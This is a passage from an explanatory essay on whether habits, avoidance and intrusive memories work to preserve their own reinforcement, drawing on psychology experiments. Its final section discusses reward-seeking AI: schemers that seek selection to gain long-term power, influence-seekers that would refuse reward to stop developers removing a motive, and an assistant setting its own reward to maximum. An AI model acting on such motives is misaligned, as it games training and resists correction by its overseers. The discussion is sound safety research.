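On his theory, attending to something painful brings a very short, intense reward, followed by a longer period in which almost no kind of reward is available. The capacity for the brief reward then recovers, usually within a fraction of a second, and the cycle starts again. The reward has to be intense enough to create an urge to attend, but short enough compared with the loss that the whole experience isn't pleasant.

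Hyperbolic discounting explains why anyone would attend to a memory that brings more pain than reward. Suppose that attending brings a reward of 10 immediately and a loss of 30 half a second later, and that k = 10 per second in Ainslie's formula. When the person chooses, the reward is worth 10 and the loss counts for only 30/(1 + 10 × 0.5) = 5, so they attend. Ten seconds earlier, the reward is worth about 0.10 and the loss counts for 0.28, so they would prefer to avoid the memory. With these numbers, the reward outweighs the loss only in the last 0.15 seconds. That may be long enough to capture attention, but it is too short for someone to walk toward the source of the pain.

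Ainslie suggests that people do not notice this alternation for the same reason they do not notice a light's rapid flicker. If the cycle is fast enough, its phases blend, and the person feels drawn into the experience while wanting to escape it. He uses this to explain pain, panic, anguish and dread. When the cycle is slower, as with tics and nail-biting, people can feel the urge separately. He mentions pursuing an intrusive memory alongside tics, as something that may be rewarding without being pleasant.

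People seem to take some part in certain experiences they dislike. Ainslie gives the examples of walkers on a cliff who find it hard not to look down, and people who go over an old humiliation or listen for a dripping tap when they want to sleep. He also notes that people with phobias improve when they practise resisting the urge to panic, and that some people can reduce the ringing of tinnitus by training their attention. These improvements would be hard to explain if such experiences simply happened to people, although most theories of attention also allow for training.

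### What would refute the reward account?

Ainslie accepted in 1992 that physiologists could not yet separate the two phases of a painful experience, but he thought experimenters had built an unpleasant experience out of rewards. When pigeons had to peck more and more times for each portion of food, they came to prefer breaks in which no food was available, yet they still pecked while they could earn food. A chance to earn reward can therefore be unpleasant overall and still control behaviour. This makes Ainslie's mechanism possible, but the pigeons' cycle was much slower than the one he proposes for pain, and hard work may be unpleasant for other reasons.

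Ainslie also finds support in brain scans. Pain activates several regions that respond to reward. In some studies, activity in the striatum rose after both reward and punishment and fell when either unexpectedly failed to arrive. If the striatum only registered that something important had happened, a surprising omission should have increased its activity too. Ainslie infers that punishment contains a component of reward. But these scans measure changes in blood flow over several seconds, so they cannot detect a reward that lasts a fraction of a second. They also cannot distinguish one set of neurons that responds to both reward and punishment from two separate sets that lie close together.

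Another difficulty is that Ainslie's account needs discounting to be far steeper for these brief rewards than for money. In the example above, k was 10 per second. With the value of 1 per day used earlier for money, a half-second delay would make almost no difference, so the loss of 30 would outweigh the reward of 10 and the person would not attend. Yet Ainslie cites evidence that a person's brain discounts different conventional rewards at the same rate. He could reply that attention is a special case, but then experiments on money provide little support for his account of pain.

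Two kinds of experiment could count against the theory. Fluorescent sensors like those Greenstreet's team used in mice can track dopamine from moment to moment, so researchers could look for a brief, reward-like signal when an animal attends to a painful cue, and then block it. If there were no such signal, or if the cue held attention just as well without it, Ainslie would lose the most obvious candidate for the reward. He might propose another signal, so researchers would need to agree in advance on what counts as reward to avoid the circularity discussed earlier.

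The second experiment would vary how much people are paid for a task. If attention goes to whatever is most rewarding at the moment, higher pay should reduce intrusions during the task, even when the task is no more demanding. Brewin's theory implies that the task's visual demands should matter more than payment, and the simplest conditioning account implies that the presence of reminders should matter most. The researchers would have to check that payment did not just make people concentrate harder. If large changes in payment had no effect on intrusions, it would be hard to argue that intrusive memories compete for attention by being rewarding.

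### Rumination, reverse replay and Tetris

Researchers cannot ethically traumatise people, so they often show healthy volunteers a distressing film and count the intrusive memories that follow. *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories* (Zetsche, Ehring and Ehlers, 2009) used this method to test whether dwelling on an event makes memories of it intrude. The 101 participants watched 17.5 minutes of footage from the aftermath of road accidents. For the next 12 minutes, one group thought about questions typical of rumination, such as why people drive so recklessly. A second group related the film to their own day and experience of traffic. A third did quiz tasks, such as naming as many African countries as possible.

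Rumination kept people sad for longer but had no significant overall effect on intrusions. Over two short rest periods, people averaged 6.4 intrusive memories after rumination, 5.9 after connecting the film with their own lives and 6.0 after the quiz. The groups also did not differ significantly when they saw reminders of the film, or in their diaries over the following week.

Participants who reported ruminating more during the task had more intrusions, whichever group they were in. But intrusions might cause rumination, or the film might have upset some people more and caused both. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because with about 33 people per group and a standard deviation of nearly 6, it could reliably detect only a difference of around four intrusions or more. Men had fewer intrusions after connecting the film with their own lives, whereas women had more when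 they saw reminders. This result needs replication because each group included only 8 to 12 men.

Other ways of recalling a film do seem to reduce intrusions. In *Hitting the Rewind Button*, Rattel, Danböck and colleagues (2024) showed 115 women a highly unpleasant film. By the next day, 81 of the women had had at least one intrusion, and the researchers randomly assigned these 81 to imagine the film rapidly in reverse, to imagine it rapidly forwards, or to do neither. Imagining it in reverse reduced distressing intrusions.

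The best-known treatment of this kind uses the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them together. Holmes and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who played it half an hour after a distressing film had fewer flashbacks over the next week than people who didn't play, but recognised details of the film just as well. The idea is that the game occupies the visual working memory that the brain would otherwise use for images of the film.

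Playing the game later also works, but apparently only after a reminder. Ella James, Holmes and colleagues (2015) divided 72 people into four groups the day after they saw a film. Those who saw stills from it and then played Tetris had fewer intrusions over the following week. Neither the stills nor the game helped alone. James's team thinks the reminder makes the memory temporarily unstable, so that the game can interfere with it as the brain stores it again.

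In 2018, Lalitha Iyadurai and colleagues tried a similar procedure with 71 people in a hospital emergency department within six hours of a road accident. Patients who thought back to the accident and then played Tetris averaged about 9 intrusive memories in the first week, compared with about 23 among patients who logged their activities in the department. After a month, the groups no longer differed significantly in symptoms. Holmes's group has since reported reductions in intrusive memories in trials with healthcare workers who had traumatic experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic.

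These results fit interference with visual memory better than Ainslie's theory, in which the game would help by being a rewarding alternative to a bad memory. The benefit lasts for days after people stop playing, and the type of task also seems to matter. In another film experiment by Holmes's group, people who played Tetris had fewer flashbacks than people with no task, but people who took part in a verbal pub quiz had *more*, even though a quiz can be just as absorbing as Tetris.

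### Does the memory seek recall?

People who say that memories "want" to return tend to conflate three separate claims: that recall strengthens a memory, that reward follows recall, and that the memory seeks recall.

The retrieval practice experiments suggest that recall can strengthen a memory without any reward. *Regulating Ruminative Web-browsing Based on the Counterbalance Modeling Approach* (2021) describes a similar self-strengthening loop in ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Exposure therapy, mental rewinding and playing Tetris after a reminder all require people to recall what upset them, yet all can reduce intrusions. Recalling an event may therefore make it easier to remember on purpose but less likely to come back uninvited, especially if the person adds new information to the memory.

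The claim that reward follows recall rests mainly on Ainslie's argument about attention to pain. The other four explanations don't require such a reward. Even if Ainslie is right, reward strengthens the act of attending, so the person could become quicker to turn toward the memory without its content changing.

The four tests apply to the claim that an intrusive memory seeks recall. Intrusive memories easily meet the cost test. Brewin's review describes a study of 62 depressed patients in which those with frequent intrusive memories were more depressed later, even after the researchers controlled for the initial severity of their symptoms. Intrusive memories also meet the influence test fairly easily. An intrusion can lower a person's mood, which makes other unhappy memories easier to recall, and someone who constantly watches for reminders will find more of them.

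No intrusive memory is known to have its own learning signal. In Ainslie's theory, attending to a memory competes with every other activity for the same kind of reward. A different thought that offered an equally intense moment of reward would compete for attention just as well, even if it permanently replaced the memory. In the other theories, errors, rewards and fears train the whole person, or at least large systems that serve many memories.

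If an intrusive memory sought its own recall, it would lead a driver who had crashed back to the junction where it happened, or to another reminder if the council closed the road. People with PTSD typically avoid reminders. They take another route, change the subject and turn off the news, even though this often does great harm to the rest of their lives.

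## Can a learned response protect itself from being unlearned?

A driver who takes a detour to avoid a junction where a crash happened feels relieved, and the relief reinforces the detour. The detour also keeps the driver from finding out that the junction is no more dangerous than any other. Avoidance easily meets the influence test, because it produces the relief that strengthens it and prevents the experience that would correct the fear. Ordinary learning rules predict both effects, so the harder question is whether avoidance ever protects itself in ways they do not predict.

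### Dogs that jumped into a shock

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne showed in 1953 how long avoidance can last. They trained dogs to avoid an electric shock by jumping over a barrier when they got a warning signal. After the experimenters turned the shock off, the dogs kept jumping, so they had no chance to discover that staying was now safe.

The experimenters then gave a dog a three-second shock if it jumped and none if it stayed where it was. According to Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, only three of the 13 dogs stopped jumping within 100 trials. The others jumped faster and more vigorously than before, and their cries suggested that they expected the shock. Jumps that brought no shock also seemed to entrench the response. In a 1957 experiment with 50 dogs, 73% of those first given ten trials without shock stopped jumping within 100 punished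 trials, compared with only 36% of those first given 200.

Later experiments support a simpler explanation than a response defending itself. The dogs had learned to jump in a situation that included shocks, so shocking them again recreated the conditions that triggered jumping. Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) describes a test of this idea by J. Merrill Carlsmith, who trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished them for running with either the same stimulus or the other one. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the stimulus they had learned to avoid. A response that acted to preserve itself should have lasted equally long under either punishment.

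Church also found no evidence that animals persisted longer because the shock depended on what they did. He thought this dependence was probably why most of them eventually stopped. In three experiments with rats, punishing avoidance ended it faster than turning the shock off.

### Safety as a reward

Krypotos, Effting and colleagues argue in *Avoidance learning* (2015) that Mowrer's two-factor theory, in which relief from fear reinforces avoidance, is incomplete. Solomon's dogs kept jumping even after hearing the warning many times without a shock, which should have reduced their fear. Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals without warning, although the passage of time might itself serve as a warning.

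Safety may instead become a reward in its own right. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained mice to cross a hurdle during a warning signal. Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when a successful crossing ended the signal. Silencing an input from the thalamus at that moment reduced the dopamine response and impaired avoidance. Computer modelling of the mice's behaviour suggested that avoidance suffered because the mice valued safety less, rather than because they were slower to learn which action to take.

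The researchers then blocked the crossing with a transparent barrier and presented the warning without any shocks. After they removed the barrier, the mice avoided about half as often as before, and the thalamic response to safety was smaller. Both recovered when the shocks returned. The mice could therefore revise their avoidance once the barrier had forced them to stay and experience the warning without a shock.

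### How a button can preserve fear

In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009), Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues found a similar effect in people. They paired neutral stimuli with electric shocks and taught participants to press a button that prevented the shock. They then presented one of the feared stimuli repeatedly without shocks. Only one of two groups could still press the button during this phase.

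When the researchers then tested both groups without the button, the group that had already gone without it no longer much expected a shock. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, had also fallen. The group that had kept the button still expected shocks and reacted strongly. Both groups had seen the stimulus without a shock, but those with the button could think it had prevented the shock.

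Precautions can have this effect even when the thing that prompts them was never dangerous. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022), half of 68 students could press a protective button when they saw a coloured square that had never come with a shock. After the button was removed, these students thought a shock about as likely as before, while the others had come to think it less likely. But the two groups did not differ in skin conductance. The researchers had also excluded 32 of their original 100 participants, half of them because they had not learned to use the button. When the researchers put the excluded people back in, the difference in how the groups' expectations changed over time disappeared.

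The evidence is inconsistent, as *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* acknowledges. In both of its experiments, a precaution that ruled out the threat prevented people from learning that the danger had passed. *Safety behaviour* (2008) argues that careful use of precautions can help early in exposure therapy, and reviews experiments in which fear fell even though people could escape or wear protective gear. Both results make sense if the effect of a precaution depends on how much a person can still learn while using it. Someone holding a spider in gloved hands can see how it behaves, which they couldn't do if they left the room.

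Studies of rats conflict on whether a history of avoidance makes fear harder to unlearn. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats that had spent 8 or 20 days learning to escape shocks by stepping onto a platform. The researchers then blocked the platform and played the warning tone without shocks for four days. At the end, the rats with 20 days of training still froze more than those with 8. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found no such effect, but its rats needed only two days of training to learn avoidance, so the length of training may explain the difference.

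### Giving up a good option too early

Avoidance can preserve a mistake even without fear. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

Suppose an option yields a gain of 4 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 6 with probability 0.3. Its average yield is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so someone whose only alternative yields nothing should keep choosing it. A learner who drops the option after a single loss will still be choosing it after ten trials only if all ten were wins, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

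A little more patience doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a learner averages all the payoffs so far and quits only if the average falls below zero. A loss on either of the first two trials would make this learner quit, and the chance of that is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. The opposite mistake, staying with a bad option, tends to correct itself. If the option won only 30% of the time, it would lose 3 on average, and a learner misled by a lucky start would keep choosing it only until the losses pulled the average below zero.

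In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) showed that the bias remains even if learners only reduce their sampling and never stop. In his example, an option is worth zero on average, and a learner tries it twice. The learner then tries it ten more times if those two payoffs average more than zero, and only once more otherwise. After a first average of +1, the ten extra tries shrink the expected overall average to about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the one extra try shrinks it only to −0.67. With normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of 1, about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

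This learner gives every observation equal weight, and its pessimistic bias comes entirely from how many observations it collects. Denrell found that even when learners follow the rules of probability perfectly, most of them can underestimate the option while their estimates are right on average. A belief can therefore survive because it leads people to avoid testing it, without any part of the mind trying to protect it.

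Denrell and March point out that slower, less precise learning and less reliable memory reduce the bias, because they make people more willing to try things again. However, people also persist longer with options that really are bad. Attention can create a similar trap, because someone who ignores a feature gets little chance to learn that it matters. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports an experiment in which people developed a biased pattern of choice linked to attending to only some of the features they saw.

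### Slower unlearning, but not growing fear

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, simulated an animal learning to avoid a shock. A warning light begins a sequence of six states, the last of which brings the shock. The animal learns to jump to safety in the first state, so it rarely visits the later ones. After the experimenter turns off the shock, the later states keep their negative values because the animal seldom enters them and so seldom updates them.

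The simulation also shows why blocking the response helps. When the animal can't jump, it passes unharmed through all six states, and their values begin to recover. They only need to recover enough for the animal to linger sometimes, after which it can learn the rest by itself. In experiments, rodents eventually stop avoiding even without blocking, because they occasionally jump late and nothing bad happens.

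Avoidance can slow the correction of a fear, but Moutoussis and colleagues argue that it can't explain how the fear grows. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a situation is safe, and that a dangerous situation would still leave them unharmed 70% of the time. After one harmless visit without precautions, the probability that it is safe should rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 26%. After ten such visits, it should be about 90%. If they take a precaution that is certain to work, they learn nothing from the visit, so the probability stays at 20%. Neither kind of harmless visit should make the situation seem more dangerous.

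But when van Dis and colleagues combined their data with two earlier studies (213 people in total), about a quarter of those who had used the protective button came to think a shock *more* likely, compared with almost nobody in the control groups. They also cite field studies in which students who repeatedly washed and disinfected their hands for a week became more concerned about contamination.

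People may treat their own precautions as evidence of danger, reasoning that they would not wash so much if there were nothing to worry about. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may instead count a harmless visit as a near miss. Someone who leaves a café unharmed but shaking may conclude that something terrible almost happened. Either way, the person's interpretation of events increases the fear beyond what avoidance does by itself.

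### Compulsions and worry

Obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) often has the same structure as the button experiments. A person has an intrusive thought, such as that a doorknob has contaminated their hands, and washes to relieve the distress. When no illness follows, the person can attribute this to the washing.

Exposure with response prevention is the first-line treatment for adults with OCD in England. A patient might touch a doorknob, for example, and then not wash. Edna Foa and colleagues tested the treatment in a 2005 trial with 122 adults. It helped 62% of the patients who started it, compared with 42% of those who took the drug clomipramine and 8% of those who took a placebo. The trial tested exposure and response prevention together, so it does not show whether preventing the response itself weakens the fear.

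Foa's group had addressed that question in 1984 by separating the two parts of the treatment. Some patients with washing compulsions touched things they feared but could still wash later. Others stopped washing but did not deliberately touch what they feared, and a third group did both. Exposure mainly reduced anxiety about contamination, and response prevention mainly reduced washing. Patients who did both improved most. Blocking a compulsion therefore seems to do little for the fear unless the person also faces what they fear, as we would expect from the simulation.

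Some compulsions may no longer depend on fear. In a 2014 study, Claire Gillan and colleagues taught people to press pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, then visibly disconnected one of the electrodes. After long training, patients with OCD were more likely than other people to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. This resembles the habits that survive devaluation, and it would help explain why some patients continue rituals they know are pointless.

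Worry may work like a mental compulsion. The psychologist Thomas Borkovec proposed that worrying in words about a possible disaster dampens the bodily alarm that a vivid image of it would cause. Because most feared events never happen, people may also come to believe that worrying prevents them. In a 2020 study by Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman, 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder wrote down their worries and later checked whether they had come true. About 91% had not, and the higher this percentage was for a person, the more they tended to improve during treatment.

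Researchers agree less about what reinforces worry. Newman and Sandra Llera argue that worrying keeps people distressed rather than calming them, and that it helps by making bad news less of a shock. *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) notes that clinicians have suggested, but not shown, how anxiety changes planning. Therapists can't physically block a thought, so nobody has an experiment on worry as clean as the one with the mice.

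### Beliefs that people avoid checking

If people can learn to avoid places and objects, they might also learn to avoid unwelcome facts, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If lions maul you on a trip, you should become less likely to plan another. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, and a brain that learned from this in the same way would stop recognising lions. Alexander infers that reward and punishment train the parts of the brain that choose actions but not the parts that identify what is there.

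Some activities fall between action and perception because people do them to find something out. Examples include turning your head to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion and opening a budgeting program when you suspect that you owe tax. If checking often brings bad news, reinforcement could teach a person not to check. More speculatively, Alexander suggests that thinking about taxes or politics may rely partly on circuits that reward can train, in which case people could also learn to make excuses for awkward facts or give them too little weight.

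There is good evidence that people avoid checking when they expect bad news. In a 2016 study, Nachum Sicherman, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that savers logged in to their retirement accounts 9.5% less often after the stock market fell. This is what we would expect if seeing bad news punishes looking, though some savers may have logged in less because they saw less reason to trade.

Evidence is mixed on how people weigh the news they do receive. David Eil and Justin Rao reported in 2011 that people who received information about how they compared with others in intelligence or attractiveness gave good news close to its proper weight but discounted bad news. In a 2019 experiment, however, Alexander Coutts found no tendency to favour good news. Punit Shah and colleagues have argued that a well-known method for measuring optimistic updating can produce an apparent bias that is only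 a statistical artefact.

Reward may even affect perception, which Alexander expected to be immune. Gregor Wilbertz and colleagues (2014) showed people a different image in each eye, so that their awareness alternated between the two. Rewarding people while they saw one of the images made it dominate for longer. This is some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement can shape what people see, but both images were really there, so people were not wrong to see either one.

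None of these experiments tests the central claim that the relief of dismissing a fact makes a person more likely to dismiss the next one. Even if it does, there need not be a sub-agent protecting the belief. A campaigner might believe, for example, that a policy failed because opponents sabotaged it. If reinforcement alone explains the belief, the campaigner should readily give it up for a more flattering one, such as that the policy succeeded after all. A sub-agent protecting the sabotage story would resist evidence that the policy succeeded as well as evidence that it failed for other reasons.

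### Protective parts

Some therapists and writers describe loops like these as the work of protective parts. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed the best-known version in the 1980s and called it Internal Family Systems. He noticed that his clients talked about their inner conflicts much as families talk about quarrels. In his scheme, "exiles" carry painful memories and feelings. "Managers" try to prevent anything that might stir up the exiles, for instance through perfectionism or avoidance. When that fails, "firefighters" try to numb the pain, perhaps with drink or a binge. Therapists ask clients to treat each part with curiosity and find out what it fears would happen if it stopped.

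Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, has tried to build this picture from simpler components. In a series of essays that began in 2019, he imagined a robot that must avoid repeating a catastrophe. The robot records what the catastrophe looked like, watches for anything similar, and interrupts what it is doing when it finds a match. It may then learn to avoid reminders of the catastrophe as well. Sotala suggests that people often fail to drop an old habit because some of their subsystems still treat dropping it as unsafe.

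Other essayists treat emotional schemas the same way. These are learned models of how some part of the world works, such as "people leave if I disappoint them". In their view, each schema has the goal of preventing the kind of hurt that created it, and schemas may use arguments, threats and self-deception against each other.

The most interesting claim in these essays is that parts change tactics. A procrastinator may find that writing a schedule helps, until writing the schedule becomes unpleasant too. The essayists think this happens because the part that dreads work has seen through the trick. If so, the part would pass the route test. But the learning rules described earlier also predict that writing the schedule will become unpleasant. Writing a schedule leads to work, so the negative value of work spreads back to the schedule, just as the value of a win spreads back to earlier positions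 in noughts and crosses.

We could distinguish these explanations by having the procrastinator try a completely new method. On the learning account, the method should work for a while and then lose its effect as the person repeatedly finds that it leads to work. A part that understood the method's purpose could make it unpleasant before the first attempt. But the person's own foresight could do the same, so an early failure would be evidence for a part only if the person did not expect the method to lead to more work.

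Critics of the parts view object that a schema is a model, not an agent. For example, a schema predicts that disappointing people will make them leave, and the rest of the mind acts on that prediction. Treating every combination of a fear and a response as a separate part also requires many more parts. Ten feared situations and five general responses, such as fleeing or appeasing, make 15 components but 50 combinations.

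Defenders reply that some urges don't look like learned relief. Someone who plays a computer game late into the night to escape a bad mood may wake up cheerful and still feel compelled to continue. Defenders take this as a sign that a part has become stuck. But an activity that has often brought relief can become rewarding for its own sake, and a wasted morning comes too late to do much to discourage it. Many critics accept that talk of parts can be useful in therapy. A person who asks what their procrastination is trying to achieve may realise that they hate their job, which is useful to know even if no part was trying to tell them.

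The clinical evidence for Internal Family Systems is thin. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to a programme based on the therapy or to education about their illness. The therapy group had less pain and better physical function afterwards, and a year later still reported less joint pain and depression. In 2017, Shelley Haddock and colleagues compared Internal Family Systems with established therapies in 37 depressed college women and found no significant difference, but the sample was too small to show that the treatments work equally well. In a 2022 study by Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues, the symptoms of 17 adults with PTSD fell considerably, but there was no control group.

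Even a large, successful trial would not show that the parts are agents, because the therapy could work through ordinary extinction. Clients recall painful experiences while feeling safe, which could weaken a fear. Schwartz himself also says that protectors willingly give up their roles once the exile they protect no longer needs them. If that is right, they aimed to prevent pain rather than to pursue their own reinforcement.

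### Protecting the person or protecting the response?

Avoidance can be very flexible. A patient who has agreed not to wash may use wipes, ask a partner for reassurance or silently repeat a phrase that makes the contamination feel less real. These actions share no movement or trigger, so they come much closer than the dogs' jumping to meeting Bennett's condition for attributing a want. But their common effect is to make the patient feel safe. Using wipes doesn't strengthen washing, and if wipes work well enough they will replace it.

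Refusing treatment looks more like self-protection, since it preserves the avoidance as a whole. But exposure therapy is frightening, so anyone who fears contamination has an obvious reason to refuse it. A better test is whether people also refuse evidence that would undermine their avoidance without frightening them.

Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them was very well dressed and would mock her clothes. In therapy, she decided to stand outside one for an hour, hidden from view, and note what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and she soon began going in. If part of her had been protecting the avoidance itself, it would be expected to stop her from gathering this evidence, but she gathered it once she could watch without being seen. One patient who had already sought help can't show whether learned responses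 protect themselves in general. A therapist could test this by offering many patients the same reassuring evidence in frightening and unfrightening forms and counting how many refuse each.

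## How do these processes compare with reward-seeking AI systems?

Researchers cannot easily test whether a person's avoidance or bad habit aims at its own reinforcement, because they cannot copy the person, give each copy a different belief about where the reinforcement comes from, and compare what the copies do. They can do this with AI systems, and they have found that training by reward can produce a system that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. However, the system as a whole seems to do this, rather than a part working against the rest.

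Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text. Later it is trained on tasks such as writing computer code, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. A learning rule then makes high-scoring attempts more likely, much as in Thorndike's law of effect. A *reward-seeker* is an AI system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward in training.

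### Does reward become the aim?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that we should not expect a system trained with reward to make reward its main aim. For example, a trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens that processing. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because nothing has reinforced an interest in the button.

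Turner disputed the argument that because training selects systems that get a lot of reward, it should produce systems that want reward. By the same logic, he replied, natural selection should have produced animals that want as many descendants as possible. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If every rewarded action leaves a tidy floor, a cleaning robot that wants tidy floors will get as much reward as one that wants reward.

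This argument is strongest for a learner that stores only a policy. Some programs instead plan by comparing possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. Critics replied that such programs do aim at reward.

Even a system that plans ahead may not try to interfere with its reward signal. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training shapes motives, distinguishes planning ahead from treating the reward process as something the system can change. The commenter imagines a health assistant rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the assistant planned ahead but took the reward process as fixed, it might force the user to exercise endlessly, whereas if it saw the process as changeable, it might set its own reward to the maximum and ignore the user's health. An assistant with no foresight could drift into either behaviour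 if it stumbled on a mild version and reward strengthened it.

Language models weaken Turner's argument because, unlike the robot, they were trained on text about graders and test scores before they received their first reward. They can reason about reward from the start, and training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not foreseen this. Whether a model comes to aim at reward therefore depends on how it was reasoning when its attempts succeeded, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

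### Which motives would training select?

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to compare possible motives. In this model, a motive gains influence over a system's behaviour when it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen that motive. To predict what training will produce, we therefore ask which motives would cause their own selection.

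Mallen's follow-up essay of January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, arranges the possibilities along a chain of causes. An action affects the reward, and the reward determines what training strengthens. Whatever training strengthens then influences the system's behaviour in deployment, when people use it for real work, and this influence has further effects on the world. Mallen describes three groups of motives that could all do about as well as possible in training:

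- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something that comes shortly before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that influence would later bring, such as long-term power, and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce equally successful behaviour.

If all three earn the same reward, other features of training might still favor one of them. A fitness-seeker has a single goal that applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it. A schemer also has to work out that selection serves its long-term plan. Training never requires this reasoning, so it might weaken or never develop. These arguments make fitness-seekers plausible, but Mallen considers it far from certain that they will arise.

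Reinforcement selects a kludge even though the kludge doesn't pursue reinforcement. Schemers pursue selection as a means to other goals, and only some fitness-seekers pursue it for its own sake.

### Reward, return and influence

The most familiar kind of fitness-seeker seeks a high reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be just part of a conversation. If a trainer scores a model once for doing a task and again for checking its own work, the task and the check are separate episodes.

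Another possibility is a system that cares only about the *return* on its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, the return is what determines how strongly training reinforces an action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Gₜ is the return on the action at step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a model takes three actions and gets a single reward of 10 after the last. If γ = 1, the return on each action is 10, the same as the reward for the episode, so a return-seeker would behave just like a model that seeks reward on the episode. If γ = 0.9, the returns are 8.1, 9 and 10, but each action's return is still highest when it helps secure the final reward.

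The two motives can favor different actions when the trainer reinforces some actions separately. Suppose that γ = 1 and the trainer adds 2 to the return on the first action if it looks tidy. A tidy first step leads to a final reward of 7 and an untidy one to a final reward of 8. The return on the first action is therefore 9 if it is tidy and 8 if it is not. A return-seeker chooses the tidy step, even though this lowers the return on later actions from 8 to 7. A system seeking the highest final reward would choose the untidy one.

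Mallen calls an action with this motive perfectly selfish. It sounds like one of Ainslie's short-lived interests, but those conflict only because people discount hyperbolically. Mallen notes that ordinary exponential discounting does not set actions against each other, because no action has a motive to keep control from the next. Selfish actions in an AI system would need some other source of conflict, such as separate approval for each action.

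An *influence-seeker* tries to keep its influence over the system's behaviour, even if this means giving up reward. The difference matters because strengthening is not always proportional to reward. Some learning rules limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action, typically to about 20%. Suppose strengthening rises in proportion to return but stops rising at a return of 1. A safe option always gives a return of 1, while a gamble gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing. A return-seeker would gamble, since the average return is 2. But the gamble would produce full strengthening only one time in five, so the safe option would strengthen a motive five times as much on average.

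A system that valued return only up to 1 would make the same choice in this example, so the choice would not prove that a system was an influence-seeker. A clearer test would offer a model a large reward now for doing something that would lead its developers to remove the motive behind that action. A reward-seeker would accept, but an influence-seeker would refuse. Only the influence-seeker pursues its own reinforcement in the full sense used for habits and memories.

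Mallen suggests that an influence-seeker might begin as a schemer that sought selection to further a long-term plan, then lose the plan because training never required it. He writes only about AI, but the personal rules Ainslie describes might similarly turn from means into ends.

These types are idealised, and Mallen expects real systems to have mixed motives. A return-seeker would not have to reason about return each time, since it could rely on conclusions it had already reached. This makes it harder to distinguish from a collection of habits.

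### Could a collection of habits do as well?

A system can earn high reward without any general aim. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case in which the system memorises a good action for every situation in training. Such a system would do as well as a reward-seeker until it met a situation that wasn't in training.

Training can spread behaviour that earns no reward. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are polite, and polite attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40%. This might happen because reading the question carefully produces both politeness and correct answers. If the next round consisted only of copies of the successful attempts, the polite share would rise from 50% to 60%, although politeness was not part of the grade.

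The Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits evolve, gives the same result. When copies are exact, the change in a trait's frequency is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Here the covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and average success is 0.5, so the change is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The simulation varied how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start. Traits spread when they correlated with high quality and declined when they correlated with low quality. Remarks about graders in a model's written reasoning could spread the same way if they happened to accompany careful work. So a model's frequent mentions of its grader do not show that it acts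 for the grader's approval.

Starting frequency also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, predicts the spread of a behaviour from its initial frequency and its advantage in reward:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

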